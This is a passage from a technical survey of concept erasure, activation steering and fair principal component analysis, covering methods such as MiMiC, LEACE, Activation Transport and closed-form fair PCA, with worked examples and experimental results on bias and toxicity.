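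For classes of other shapes, matching means and covariances can leave a great deal of information about the class. Suppose the representation is a single number x. Class 0 is equally likely to be at −1 or 1, and class 1 is at 0 with probability ¾ and at −2 or 2 with probability ⅛ each. Both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, so MiMiC changes nothing. But if the classes are equally common, guessing class 1 when x² is below ½ and class 0 otherwise is right 87.5% of the time. This does not contradict the guarantee for quadratic predictors, because that guarantee is for convex losses and accuracy is not one.

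### Bias by neighbours

Even when no linear predictor can recover a concept, inputs of the same class may still lie close together. Gonen and Goldberg described this problem in word embeddings in 2019 and called it bias by neighbours, and Singh and colleagues take it up. It matters for any method that compares an input with similar ones, such as a recruiter's search for candidates who resemble a past hire.

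Singh and colleagues define the expected bias by neighbours as the absolute difference between two average squared distances. The first is between two members of class 0, and the second is between a member of class 0 and a member of class 1. The members of each pair are drawn independently.

For any independent vectors U and V, the mixed terms vanish and the average squared distance is

E‖U − V‖² = ‖E[U] − E[V]‖² + tr Cov(U) + tr Cov(V).

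Two members of class 0 are therefore 2 tr Σ₀ apart on average, and members of different classes are ‖δ‖² + tr Σ₀ + tr Σ₁ apart. The bias is the absolute value of

‖δ‖² + tr Σ₁ − tr Σ₀.

MiMiC makes the means and the covariance matrices equal, so after the edit this is zero.

The proof uses the covariance matrices only through their traces, so it would work for any edit that equalises the means and the total variances. One could add δ and then stretch class 0 by the same factor in every direction. In the example, class 0 has a total variance of 2 and class 1 of 4.25, and the factor is the square root of 2.125, or about 1.46:

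| Edit to class 0 | Its covariance afterwards | Cost per steered vector | Average squared distance within class 0 | Average squared distance between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | diag(1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 10.25 |
| Add δ | diag(1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 6.25 |
| Add δ and stretch evenly | diag(2.125, 2.125) | 4.42 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| MiMiC | diag(4, ¼) | 5.25 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The even stretch removes the expected bias and changes the representations less than MiMiC does, but it leaves the classes with visibly different shapes. The bias can also be zero when the means differ, if the total variance of class 0 exceeds that of class 1 by ‖δ‖². A bias of zero is therefore weak evidence that an edit has hidden anything.

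The expected bias is also an average over the whole distribution, and Singh and colleagues warn that small neighbourhoods may remain biased. In an extreme case, eight tight clusters are spaced evenly around a circle and alternate between the two classes. Both classes then have the same mean and covariance matrix, so the expected bias is zero, no quadratic predictor beats a constant guess under a convex loss, and MiMiC changes nothing. Yet the nearest neighbours of every point belong to its own class, so the proposition can't replace counting neighbours directly. Singh and colleagues also did this count on biographies, with good results for MiMiC.

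### Do networks rely on means and covariances?

A developer who steers a model wants the later layers to process the edited representations like those of the target class. Whether matching means and covariances achieves this depends on how much those layers rely on these two statistics.

There is some reason to expect networks to use covariances early in training. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) found that image classifiers rely first on means and covariances and only later on higher-order statistics, which involve products of three or more coordinates. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes the same order in a perceptron, a very simple classifier.

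To explain why networks learn lower-order statistics first, Belrose and colleagues expand a network's loss as a power series around the average input. Averaged over the data, the series contains the covariances and then the higher-order statistics, each multiplied by a derivative of the loss and divided by a factorial. The factorials make the later terms small at first, but training can increase the derivatives until those terms matter.

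To test this, they trained classifiers on ordinary images and, at intervals during training, evaluated them on edited ones. They edited the images with the Gaussian transport map from each class to every other class, the same map MiMiC uses. An edited picture of an airplane might have the pixel means and covariances of the bird pictures but still look like an airplane to a person. They counted a classification as correct if it matched the target class, here "bird". With ten classes, random guessing would score 10%, and a network unaffected by the edit would score far lower, because it would still classify the picture as "airplane".

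On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, every model scored well above 10% at some point in training. One architecture, ConvNeXt, peaked at over 40% after 1,024 of its 65,536 training steps. Scores then fell, often to below 10% by the end of training. They fell much less on simple datasets such as handwritten digits, probably because means and covariances determine most of what those images look like.

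The same paper tested the reverse, with synthetic images that kept the low-order statistics of a class but were otherwise as random as possible. Networks early in training classified many of these correctly. On some datasets they did better on images with independently drawn pixels than on real photographs.

Language models showed a similar pattern. Belrose and colleagues proved that the frequencies of tokens and short token sequences are equivalent to statistics of this kind. They then generated random text that matched real text only in its frequencies of single tokens or pairs. The Pythia models, a family released at many stages of training, got better at predicting this text over roughly the first 64 to 256 steps, then worse until about step 1,024. After that they improved again, apparently because they had learned to infer the pattern from the preceding text.

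People steer fully trained models, so the image results are evidence against the idea that matching means and covariances makes a model treat one class as another. This evidence is not conclusive, because the edits changed raw pixels rather than hidden representations. A language model has little nonlinear computation left near its output, so the low-order statistics of a representation may well matter more there than those of an image.

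### Steering by transporting activations

The computation needed to find the Gaussian map with full covariance matrices grows with the cube of the number of coordinates, so Belrose and colleagues kept to small images. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, avoided this by transporting each coordinate separately. In one dimension, the optimal map sends the lowest 1% of the source values to the lowest 1% of the target values, and so on upwards.

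They call the framework Activation Transport, or AcT, and simplify the one-dimensional maps further. Mean-AcT only shifts each coordinate, which amounts to adding δ at every layer. Linear-AcT also rescales it. It sorts the source values and the target values, pairs them in order, and fits a straight line through the pairs by least squares. The slope is

ω = r σ₁/σ₀,

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of the coordinate in the two classes and r is the correlation between the paired values. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the variance of the target instead of the source, which would shrink a coordinate that the map ought to stretch.) Linear-AcT therefore matches every coordinate's mean exactly. It matches the standard deviation exactly only when r is 1, which requires the two sets of values to have the same shape, and otherwise falls slightly short.

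For Gaussian classes with the covariances of the example, Linear-AcT and MiMiC are the same map, diag(2, ½), because the coordinates are uncorrelated. The two maps differ when the classes have different correlations. Suppose every coordinate has the same variance in both classes, but x₁ and x₂ are correlated only in class 1. Linear-AcT then only adds δ, so a quadratic predictor can still use the product of the two coordinates' distances from their means to tell the classes apart.

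An edit at one layer changes the input to the next, so AcT fits the layers in order, each time running the model with the earlier edits in place. A strength λ between 0 and 1 sets how far each activation moves towards its transported value. For toxicity, AcT does not change values outside the range of the fitting data.

The experiments give only modest support for matching spread as well as means. When the language model Gemma-2-2B continued 1,000 prompts, a classifier flagged 4.17% of the continuations as toxic. Mean-AcT reduced this to 0.54% and Linear-AcT to 0.56%, so the rescaling made little difference. Rescaling helped slightly on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Accuracy there rose from 21.1% to 25.1% with Mean-AcT and to 26.0% with Linear-AcT. The clearest benefit was in choosing the strength. When Rodríguez and colleagues tried to make the model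 write about a chosen concept, Linear-AcT worked best at a strength of about 1, as the theory predicts, while Mean-AcT needed about 2.5 times δ.

The successor, LinEAS, uses the same kind of map but fits all the layers together. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein et al., 2025) argues that fitting one layer at a time ignores each edit's effect on later layers. LinEAS instead minimises a single loss, summed over all layers and coordinates. For each coordinate, the loss is the average squared difference between the sorted edited values and the sorted target values, known as the squared one-dimensional Wasserstein distance. This is zero only if the coordinate has the same distribution in both sets. However, the loss does not compare correlations between coordinates, and the maps can still only shift and rescale. Fitted on 32 toxic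 and 32 harmless sentences, LinEAS reduced the toxicity of Gemma-2-2B by a factor of 5.5. An optional penalty leaves most coordinates unedited.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues combined LinEAS with their input-dependent strength and trained both together. With the Wasserstein loss alone, the learned strengths were close to 1 for every input, because nothing in that loss favored leaving an activation unchanged. To make the strength selective, they had to add a penalty on changes to inputs that did not need steering.

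*Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that AcT and LinEAS fit their maps to activations averaged over each example's tokens, but then apply the maps to individual tokens. This matters little for a translation, because averaging within examples of similar length barely changes the overall mean. But the averages vary less than the individual tokens, so a slope that matches the spread of the averages may not match the spread of the tokens.

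Methods from 2026 also let the direction of the edit depend on the input. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) rescale activations to lie on a sphere and fit a Schrödinger bridge, a random process that carries one whole distribution to another while staying as close as possible to a reference process. They report better results than earlier methods in nearly all their tests of helpfulness, truthfulness and toxicity.

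Abdullaev and colleagues object that a concept may take several forms. Toxic text, for example, includes both threats and obscenity. Their method, CHaRS, divides each class into clusters and uses optimal transport to decide how much of each source cluster goes to each target cluster. Each source cluster gets its own displacement towards a weighted average of the target clusters' centres, and each input moves by a mixture of these displacements that gives more weight to the nearest clusters. In theory, each pair of clusters could have its own Gaussian map, with its own covariances. They dropped the covariances because the estimates were too noisy, so CHaRS uses only cluster means.

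Makarov (2026) proved in *One Vector or Many?* that this brings the method closer to ordinary steering than it appears. If each displacement is weighted by the size of its source cluster, the starting points average to the source mean μ₀. The end points average to the target mean μ₁, because the transport plan has to fill each target cluster in proportion to its size. The average displacement is therefore δ, however the plan pairs the clusters. CHaRS can differ from adding δ only to the extent that an input's mixture differs from the cluster sizes.

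With default settings, the mixture method CHaRS performs about the same as Mean-AcT. Makarov compared them on two models, at two strengths, for toxicity and fluency, and they were equivalent in all eight tests, within margins of 10% for toxicity and 2% for fluency. Makarov then built a variant with 32 clusters that assigns each token mainly to the nearest ones. At three times the normal strength, it left 37% to 39% less toxicity than adding δ on one model and 51% to 61% less on the other. But a nearly constant vector built from the same clusters also left 14% to 30% less toxicity than δ, so part of the gain may come from a better single direction rather than from treating inputs differently.

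## Fair PCA: keeping only directions in which the groups agree

The erasing and steering maps so far keep the number of coordinates the same. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces it from d to a chosen k. After subtracting the overall mean from the data, PCA finds the k-dimensional subspace for which projection moves the points by the smallest total squared distance. This subspace also keeps the most variance, because the average squared distance is the variance in the dropped directions. It is spanned by the k eigenvectors of the covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalues.

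In the two-dimensional example, the covariance matrix of all the points has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its eigenvalues are 3, in the direction (1,1)/√2, and 1, so projecting onto that direction keeps three quarters of the variance. It also keeps part of the difference between the classes, whose projected means are √2 apart. In fair PCA, the projection must also hide which class, or group, a point belongs to.

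### A different method with the same name

"Fair PCA" can also mean balancing reconstruction error between groups, which has little to do with hiding group membership. In *The Price of Fair PCA*, Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018) found that ordinary PCA reconstructed photographs of women's faces less accurately than men's, even when they sampled both equally often. They define a group's loss as its average reconstruction error minus the lowest average error that any projection to the same number of dimensions could achieve for that group alone. Their fair PCA minimises the larger of the two groups' losses, and at the optimum the losses are equal.

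*Hidden Convexity of Fair PCA and Fast Solver via Eigenvalue Optimization* (Shen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) solves this version of the problem eight times faster than the original approach. *Fair PCA, One Component at a Time* (2025) builds the projection one direction at a time, and *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* (2026) balances the worst-off group's loss against the overall error. But a projection can reconstruct data from men and women equally well and still keep the two groups far apart. Samadi and colleagues say explicitly that they do not aim to hide the sensitive attribute.

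### Bounding means and covariances

The version that does hide group membership began with Olfat and Aswani's *Convex Formulations for Fair Principal Component Analysis* (2018). They call a projection fair to within Δ if, for every classifier in a chosen family and every cut-off, the shares of the two groups that score above the cut-off differ by at most Δ. This is a condition on decisions, so equal average scores do not guarantee it.

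To get conditions they could compute, they approximated each group by a Gaussian. Take a linear score with means m₀ and m₁ and variances s₀ and s₁ in the two groups. Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far two distributions can differ in the probability of any event, then gives

Δ ≤ ½ √( s₀/s₁ + (m₁ − m₀)²/s₁ + log(s₁/s₀) − 1 ).

The right-hand side is zero when the means and variances agree. On the diagonal of the example, where the class means are √2 apart and each class has variance 2.5, the bound is 0.45, and the true value for normally distributed classes is 0.35.

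Olfat and Aswani therefore maximise the variance that the projection keeps while holding the groups' projected means and covariance matrices close together. Let U be the matrix whose columns are the k chosen directions, and let P = UUᵀ. The variance kept is the trace of PΣ, and the squared distance between the projected means is δᵀPδ. Both are linear in P, so they are easy to handle. The requirement that P have rank k is harder, so they require only that its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at most k. The result is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem over matrices that standard solvers can handle.

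They tested it on 15 public datasets, keeping five dimensions and measuring Δ on held-out data. Requiring equal means lowered Δ for linear classifiers on all 15. On a wine dataset it fell from 0.97 to 0.21. A nonzero Δ is expected, because the means are equal only on the training data and Δ depends on the best cut-off. Adding the covariance condition lowered Δ further for Gaussian-kernel classifiers, which can draw curved boundaries, on 12 of the 15. On the wine data it fell from 0.51 to 0.13, but the projection then kept only 10% of the variance, compared with 37% under equal means and 50% under ordinary PCA.

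Olfat and Aswani also tested clustering, which needs no trained classifier and which health insurers might use to sort customers by activity patterns. They reduced a week of movement data from about 6,000 women to five dimensions and divided the women into three clusters. After ordinary PCA, the share of women over 40 ranged from 9% to 43% across clusters. With equal means it ranged from 33% to 39%, and with both conditions from 36% to 37%.

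### Matching whole distributions

Two groups can have different distributions even when their means and covariances are equal. *Fast and Efficient MMD-based Fair PCA via Optimization over Stiefel Manifold* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives a three-dimensional example. One group is a single Gaussian stretched along the direction (1,1,1). The other consists of two round clusters, centred on (1,1,1) and (−1,−1,−1). Both groups have mean zero and the same covariance matrix, so the semidefinite program has nothing to correct and leaves the two clusters visible.

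Lee, Kim and colleagues instead compare the groups by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The squared MMD is the average similarity between two points from group 0, plus the average between two points from group 1, minus twice the average between one point from each group. If similarity is a Gaussian function of distance, the squared MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical. Their method merged the clusters. Only the plane perpendicular to (1,1,1) makes the distributions identical, but it keeps only 6% of the variance, compared with 97% for ordinary PCA.

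This approach gives up convexity by searching directly over matrices with perpendicular unit columns. It increases a penalty until the discrepancy falls below a tolerance, and its guarantees cover only local optima. Lee, Kim and colleagues, who include Olfat, argue that the semidefinite program is worse in practice, because it becomes very slow in high dimensions and loosening the rank condition can lose a good deal of variance.

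### The closed form

In *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*, Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023) start with the strictest goal, that no function of the projected point depends on the group. They show that this can be impossible. For example, all of group 0 could be at the origin, with group 1 spaced evenly around a circle centred there. Projecting the points onto any line through the origin sends group 0 to zero and nearly all of group 1 elsewhere, so checking whether the projected value is zero reveals the group of nearly every point.

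Fair PCA weakens the goal in two ways. It considers only linear scores of the projected point, and it requires those scores to be uncorrelated with the group rather than independent of it. The circle example shows that both changes are needed, because the projected number is itself a linear score and is uncorrelated with the group but not independent of it.

The weaker problem has an exact solution. With the overall mean subtracted from the data, the algorithm is:

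1. Give each point xᵢ a label zᵢ of 0 or 1 for its group, and subtract the average label z̄.
2. Multiply each point by its centred label and add up the results, to get the vector c = Σ(zᵢ − z̄)xᵢ.
3. Find d − 1 unit vectors that are perpendicular to c and to one another, and make them the columns of a matrix R.
4. Run ordinary PCA on the shorter vectors Rᵀx, and make the k directions it finds the columns of a matrix Λ.
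5. Set U = RΛ. The new representation of x is Uᵀx.

The third step restricts U to matrices with Uᵀc = 0. The vector c is the cross-covariance of the data with the label, multiplied by the number of points, so it is a multiple of δ. The constraint therefore holds exactly when Uᵀδ = 0, which means that the groups' projected means are equal. Fair PCA is ordinary PCA restricted to the directions in which the group means are equal.

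In the two-dimensional example, δ is horizontal, so only the vertical direction is left. Fair PCA represents each point by x₂ alone and keeps half the variance, whereas ordinary PCA kept three quarters. When k is d − 1, as here, the fourth step drops nothing, and the algorithm makes the same projection as spectral attribute removal.

The closed form solves a special case of the semidefinite program, in which the limit on the means is zero and the covariance condition is left out. The program then requires δᵀPδ = 0. Because P has no negative eigenvalues, this forces Pδ = 0, and the rest is ordinary PCA among the directions perpendicular to δ. The results that Olfat and Aswani obtained using only the equal-means constraint therefore also hold for this algorithm, which reaches the same answer with a few lines of linear algebra.

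Kleindessner and colleagues extend the method to more than two groups and to several attributes. With m groups there is one vector c per group, and k can be at most d − m + 1. Each additional attribute adds a vector for each of its groups. This equalises the means for gender and for race separately, but it can leave women of one race at a disadvantage, as Olfat and Aswani warn of their own method. Treating every combination of gender and race as its own group would fix this as far as the means are concerned, but with two genders and four races it would remove up to seven directions instead of four.

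An employer who cares only about treating qualified applicants alike can compute c from those applicants alone. A kernel version equalises the means of nonlinear features of the data. Users who want to give up some fairness for accuracy can append the ordinary PCA coordinates, multiplied by a small number λ. This works only if the later model penalises large weights, because otherwise it can scale those coordinates back up.

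### When equal means hide everything

Kleindessner and colleagues prove that if both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Σ, then equalising their means with a projection is enough to remove all information about the group.

A linear projection of a Gaussian is Gaussian, so after projection group 0 has the distribution N(Uᵀμ₀, UᵀΣU) and group 1 has N(Uᵀμ₁, UᵀΣU). When Uᵀμ₀ = Uᵀμ₁, these distributions are the same, so no function of the projected point, however complicated, can distinguish the groups. If the classes in the two-dimensional example are Gaussian, x₂ follows N(0, 2) in both and carries no information about the class.

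The proof holds even if U is not a projection, as long as it is an affine map that treats both groups alike and equalises their means. LEACE therefore also removes all information about group membership from such data. The result depends mainly on the assumption that the groups share a covariance matrix, which real groups seldom do.

### Why matching covariances can be impossible

Where the covariance matrices differ, one can ask for a projection that equalises them as well. Kleindessner and colleagues add the condition

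Uᵀ(Σ₀ − Σ₁)U = 0.

Whether any projection U gives both groups the same variance depends on the signs of the differences in variance. Suppose that two directions remain after equalising the means, and that Σ₀ − Σ₁ on them is diag(3, −3), so group 0 varies more along the first axis and group 1 varies more along the second. The two differences average to zero along the diagonal (1,1)/√2, so projecting onto it gives both groups the same variance. If Σ₀ − Σ₁ is instead diag(3, 1), the difference in variance along a unit vector (a, b) is 3a² + b², which is at least 1. Group 0 then varies more in every direction, so no projection can equalise the variances.

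In general, one can mix a direction in which group 0 varies more with one in which group 1 does, in proportions that make the differences in variance cancel. For differences of 3 and −1, the mixture (1, √3)/2 works. The largest k for which an exact solution exists is therefore the number of zero eigenvalues of the difference matrix plus the smaller of its counts of positive and negative eigenvalues. A 768-entry representation has 767 directions left after the means agree, so 383 dimensions could survive if the eigenvalues are split as evenly as possible between positive and negative, and none could if one group varies more in every direction.

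A steering map avoids this obstacle because it can transform one group and leave the other unchanged. If Σ₀ is diag(4, 2) and Σ₁ is diag(1, 1), the difference is diag(3, 1), but MiMiC can still match the two by shrinking group 0 by a factor of 2 along the first axis and √2 along the second. It can match any two full-rank covariance matrices. However, the developer has to know each input's group when applying the map, while fair PCA needs the labels only for fitting.

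Kleindessner and colleagues match the covariances approximately. They compute the eigenvectors of the difference matrix on the remaining directions, keep the l eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are closest to zero, and run PCA within their span. A smaller l brings the covariances closer together. In a ten-dimensional test on two Gaussians with very different shapes, using l = 5 and k = 2, this method hid group membership, while matching only the means did not.

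However, the approximation can miss exact solutions because it discards directions in which the groups differ and does not search for combinations of them whose differences cancel. For diag(3, −3) with l and k both equal to 1, it keeps one of the two axes, which leaves a difference of 3, although the diagonal between the axes would leave none.

In *Fair Streaming Principal Component Analysis*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2023) define fair PCA by this kind of deletion. They remove δ and the m directions in which the groups' second moments (average products of coordinates) differ most, then run PCA on the rest. A solution always exists as long as enough directions remain, because the definition does not require the covariances to match. Using this definition, they prove how many samples the method needs, a number that grows without limit as one group becomes rarer.

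It also let them process data in batches without storing a full covariance matrix. They used this on full-size colour photographs of celebrities, which have 38,804 pixels per colour channel and would need a matrix with 1.5 billion entries. With "wears glasses" as the group, the edit added glasses to faces without them, and it blurred sunglasses and added eyes behind them. Kleindessner and colleagues had found similar effects on smaller greyscale versions. Their method hid glasses, beards and moustaches but failed for hats and baldness, where every edited face looked bareheaded with a full head of hair. They suspect that hats vary too much for one average difference to capture.

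### Experiments

Kleindessner and colleagues first reran a test from Lee, Kim and colleagues, with two Gaussian groups in up to 100 dimensions and k = 5. Ordinary PCA kept about half the variance, and a linear classifier could identify the group with an error rate under 2%. Fair PCA kept over 30% of the variance and reduced the squared MMD from above 0.5 to below 0.07. The other fair methods reduced the MMD further but kept less variance, and all the fair methods hid the group from linear classifiers about equally well.

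The methods differed most in speed. At 100 dimensions, the semidefinite program ran for more than 2,000 seconds on a laptop, and the method of Lee, Kim and colleagues ran for about 1.3 seconds. At 800 dimensions, their method took 43 seconds and iterative nullspace projection took about 1,270, while fair PCA and its variants never took more than half a second.

The more informative test used 2,261 records from Adult Income, a set of US census data. The task was to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 a year, and the groups were men and women. The parity gap is the difference between the shares of men and of women whom a classifier places above $50,000. These are the averages over ten random splits of the data, at ten dimensions:

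| Method | Variance kept | Linear classifier: accuracy | Linear classifier: gap | Kernel classifier: accuracy | Kernel classifier: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | 21.8% | 82.7% | 0.18 | 93.6% | 0.16 |
| Fair PCA | 19.6% | 81.3% | 0.04 | 93.4% | 0.16 |
| Fair PCA, covariance variant (l = 48) | 12.8% | 75.1% | 0.00 | 86.9% | 0.09 |
| Fair kernel PCA | – | 78.3% | 0.02 | 79.9% | 0.04 |
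| Olfat and Aswani, strict setting | 15.5% | 77.7% | 0.03 | 91.7% | 0.13 |
| Lee, Kim and colleagues, strict setting | 12.4% | 75.1% | 0.00 | 83.6% | 0.05 |

Equalizing the group means removed most of the linear classifier's gap and lowered its accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, but it changed nothing for the kernel classifier. The covariance variant cut the kernel classifier's gap to 0.09 but lowered its accuracy by more than six percentage points.

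Some of the zeros in the table are less impressive than they look. In this dataset 75.1% of people earn $50,000 or less, so a linear classifier with 75.1% accuracy does no better than one that predicts $50,000 or less for everyone, which would have no gap under any representation.

The kernel classifier's gap is also hard to interpret. Men and women in the data have different incomes, so a classifier that is nearly always right must show a gap. The same experiment on German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan records with age as the group, shows this effect. The kernel classifier was 99.9% accurate under both ordinary and fair PCA, and the gap was 0.12 for both, which must be close to the difference in the labels. Such accuracy is implausibly high for credit data and suggests that the classifier had memorised the records used to score it. The squared MMD on Adult Income, which does not depend on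 the task, fell from 0.195 to 0.014 with fair PCA and to 0.004 with the covariance variant. Equal means therefore brought the distributions much closer, although the kernel classifier's gap did not change.

Lee, Cho and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger version of Adult Income, with 31,655 training records and two dimensions. Equalizing the group means reduced the kernel classifier's gap from 0.19 to 0.07 and its accuracy from 82.4% to 80.6%. Also removing 15 or more second-moment directions brought the gap to zero but lowered accuracy to about 75.5%, again roughly the score from always predicting the majority answer.

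The rival notion of fairness did not help with parity, as one would expect. When Kleindessner and colleagues ran Samadi and colleagues' method on the small version at ten dimensions, the gap was 0.13 for the linear classifier and 0.18 for the kernel classifier.

### Successors

*Fair CCA for Fair Representation Learning* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later applied the same constraint to canonical correlation analysis, which takes two sets of measurements of the same people and projects each so that the two projections are highly correlated. In the paper, the measurements are two kinds of brain scan, used for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. Each projection is restricted to directions perpendicular to that scan's own mean difference, and the analysis then runs as usual. The paper describes the projected features as independent of the sensitive attribute, but the constraint only guarantees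 that they have zero covariance with it.

*Incorporating Fairness Constraints into Archetypal Analysis* (2025) does the same for archetypal analysis, which describes each point as a mixture of a few extreme profiles, by requiring the mixture weights to be uncorrelated with the group. *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis* (2025) starts from the directions that predict the outcome and splits them into a part shared with the sensitive attribute and a part perpendicular to it, so a user can choose how much of the shared part to keep.

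The most ambitious successor, *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026), is nonlinear. It passes each representation through many randomly chosen cosine functions, deletes the directions along which the groups' average cosines differ, and trains the rest of the network on what remains. It can also delete directions in which the covariances differ. The idea is attractive because if two groups had the same averages for enough such cosines before any deletion, their distributions would be almost identical.

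Deleting the differences afterwards is a weaker step, though, because it only equalises the means of the remaining features. This protects against linear predictors that use those features, just as fair PCA does with the original coordinates. But the cosines all come from the same representation and are highly redundant, so even after a few combinations are deleted, a nonlinear predictor can often recover the original vector, and therefore the group, from those that remain. Mogharabin and colleagues prove full independence only under an additional assumption about how the groups differ.

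## What mean-matching does in experiments

If equal class means are what matters, erasing a concept and steering one class onto the other should have nearly the same effect on a linear classifier trained afterwards. The two edits put the shared mean in different places, but a new classifier can adjust its constant term to compensate. Singh and colleagues compared the two edits on the *Bias in Bios* biographies, where a classifier predicts which of 28 professions a person has.

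### Gender and profession

They measured bias as De-Arteaga and colleagues did. For each profession, they compared the share of men the classifier labels correctly with the share of women it labels correctly. The difference is the gap in true positive rate. To combine the gaps for the 28 professions, they squared them, averaged the squares and took the square root, so that gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. A result of 0.155 means, roughly, that the shares differ by 15 or 16 percentage points in a typical profession.

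Singh and colleagues took representations of biographies from the last layers of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. They edited the representations with LEACE, with mean-matching (adding δ to those that a gender classifier labelled male) and with MiMiC, which also matches the covariances. They then trained a new profession classifier on each edited set.

| Edit | BERT: gap | BERT: accuracy | GPT-2: gap | GPT-2: accuracy | Llama 2: gap | Llama 2: accuracy |
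|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 | 79.9% | 0.168 | 67.6% | 0.143 | 78.6% |
| LEACE | 0.137 | 79.7% | 0.093 | 67.0% | 0.133 | 79.5% |
| Mean-matching | 0.141 | 79.7% | 0.094 | 67.0% | 0.139 | 79.7% |
| MiMiC | 0.093 | 78.5% | 0.070 | 66.0% | 0.085 | 78.3% |

LEACE and mean-matching leave gaps within 0.006 of each other in every model, at almost the same accuracy, so the two edits behave alike here. The edited representations still differ, because LEACE removes all variation along one direction while mean-matching keeps the scatter within each gender. Variation along one direction out of 768 evidently makes little difference to predicting professions. Mean-matching leaves a slightly larger gap in all three models, perhaps because the gender classifier was wrong about 3% of the time.

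Equalising the means cut the gap in true positive rate between men and women by about 44% in GPT-2, but by no more than 12% in BERT and 7% in Llama 2. The theorem does not guarantee a larger reduction, because the gap is measured within each profession, while the edits equalise the averages of all men and all women. As He and colleagues proved, an edit cannot hide gender both overall and within each profession without also destroying the linear signal for the profession.

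MiMiC reduced the gap by at least 40% in every model and lowered accuracy by between 0.3 and 1.6 percentage points. Matching covariances can help even against a linear classifier because the true positive rate depends on how many scores fall on the right side of the decision boundary. If two groups have the same average score but one varies more, different shares of them will fall on that side.

MiMiC also did better on bias by neighbours. Singh and colleagues sampled 1,000 biographies and counted how many of each one's nearest neighbours, up to 128, described someone of the same gender. After MiMiC, about 52% of the 128 nearest did. Singh and colleagues call this the chance level because 52% of the biographies describe men. But the chance that two random biographies match in gender is 0.52² + 0.48², or about 50%, so a little clustering probably remained.

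### What happens when the classifier is retrained

An experiment in *LEACE* shows how much depends on who trains what, and when. It used BERT representations of the same biographies. Erasing gender reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. The correlation between a profession's gap and its percentage of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier on the edited representations, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158. (The description of the set-up is ambiguous, but the word "re-fitting" implies that the first figures came from a classifier trained before the edit.)

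So only about a third of the improvement survived retraining. The guarantee covers every linear predictor, including the refitted classifier, so each of the classifier's scores still has the same average over all men as over all women. But the edited representations still contain features that differ between men and women in the same profession, and some of these help to predict the profession. Retraining fits the weights to predict the profession as well as possible, so the new classifier relies more on these features than the old one did.

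The results of Singh and colleagues fit this account. They always trained the classifier after the edit, and LEACE lowered the gap in BERT by only 12%. *LEACE* reports a reduction of 20% with a refitted classifier and 58% with the classifier trained before the edit. An employer who publishes edited representations for others to train on should therefore expect the smaller benefit. A developer who edits a layer inside a finished language model is better placed, because the later layers stay unchanged.

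### Dialect and sentiment

Singh and colleagues could not control how strongly gender was associated with profession in the biographies, so they also ran an experiment on tweets in which they controlled the association between dialect and sentiment. The tweets were in African-American English or Standard American English and were labelled positive or negative according to their emojis. Half of the tweets were in each dialect and half were positive, but the researchers varied the share of African-American English tweets that were positive.

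As this share rose, a sentiment classifier trained on Llama 2's representations treated the two dialects more and more differently. After the Standard American English tweets were steered onto the mean of the other dialect's tweets, the difference in treatment no longer depended on the share. MiMiC did no better than mean-matching here. The bias came from an association that the researchers had built into the labels, and a linear classifier picks up such an association mostly through the means.

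Accuracy fell from 75.9% to 75.1% when half of the African-American English tweets were positive, and to 63.5% when 95% of them were. Singh and colleagues call the effect moderate, which is fair only for the first figure. The theory predicts the large loss. When 95% of one dialect's tweets and 5% of the other's are positive, the difference between the dialect means contains nine tenths of the difference between positive and negative tweets, so an edit that removes the dialect difference must also remove most of the sentiment difference.

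### Toxicity in generated text

The experiments so far used small classifiers trained on edited vectors. Singh and colleagues also tested whether mean-matching changes what a language model writes. They fitted both steering maps on comments with human toxicity labels and applied them to the last hidden state of GPT-2 large at each step of generation. They gave the model 10,000 harmless prompts and sampled 25 continuations of each, up to 20 tokens long. An automatic rater, Perspective API, estimated the probability that a person would find each continuation toxic. The main measure is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts.

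Mean-matching lowered this expected maximum toxicity from 0.39 to 0.33, and MiMiC lowered it to 0.29. MiMiC came close to DAPT, which trains the model further on harmless text and scored 0.27. The best rival in the comparison, DExperts, reached 0.21. DExperts also produced more fluent text than either steering map, as measured by perplexity, which is lower when a larger model assigns the text a higher probability. The perplexity was 24.7 for the unedited model, 27.2 for DExperts, 28.0 for mean-matching and 30.7 for MiMiC. The steering maps need no extra training of the model and no gradients during generation, and Singh and colleagues point out that every rival needs one or the other.

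Singh and colleagues suggest that the maps fell short because they fitted the maps to the last tokens of whole sentences but applied them mid-sentence, where the representations may be distributed differently. They also mention that an affine map is limited in what it can do. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test either of them.

Moving representations by δ changed the output in the intended direction, but equal means may not be the cause. The same edit also moves representations towards the harmless side, which alone could lower toxicity. These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-2 is an old model that was not trained to follow instructions or refuse requests.

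### Replacing one concept with another

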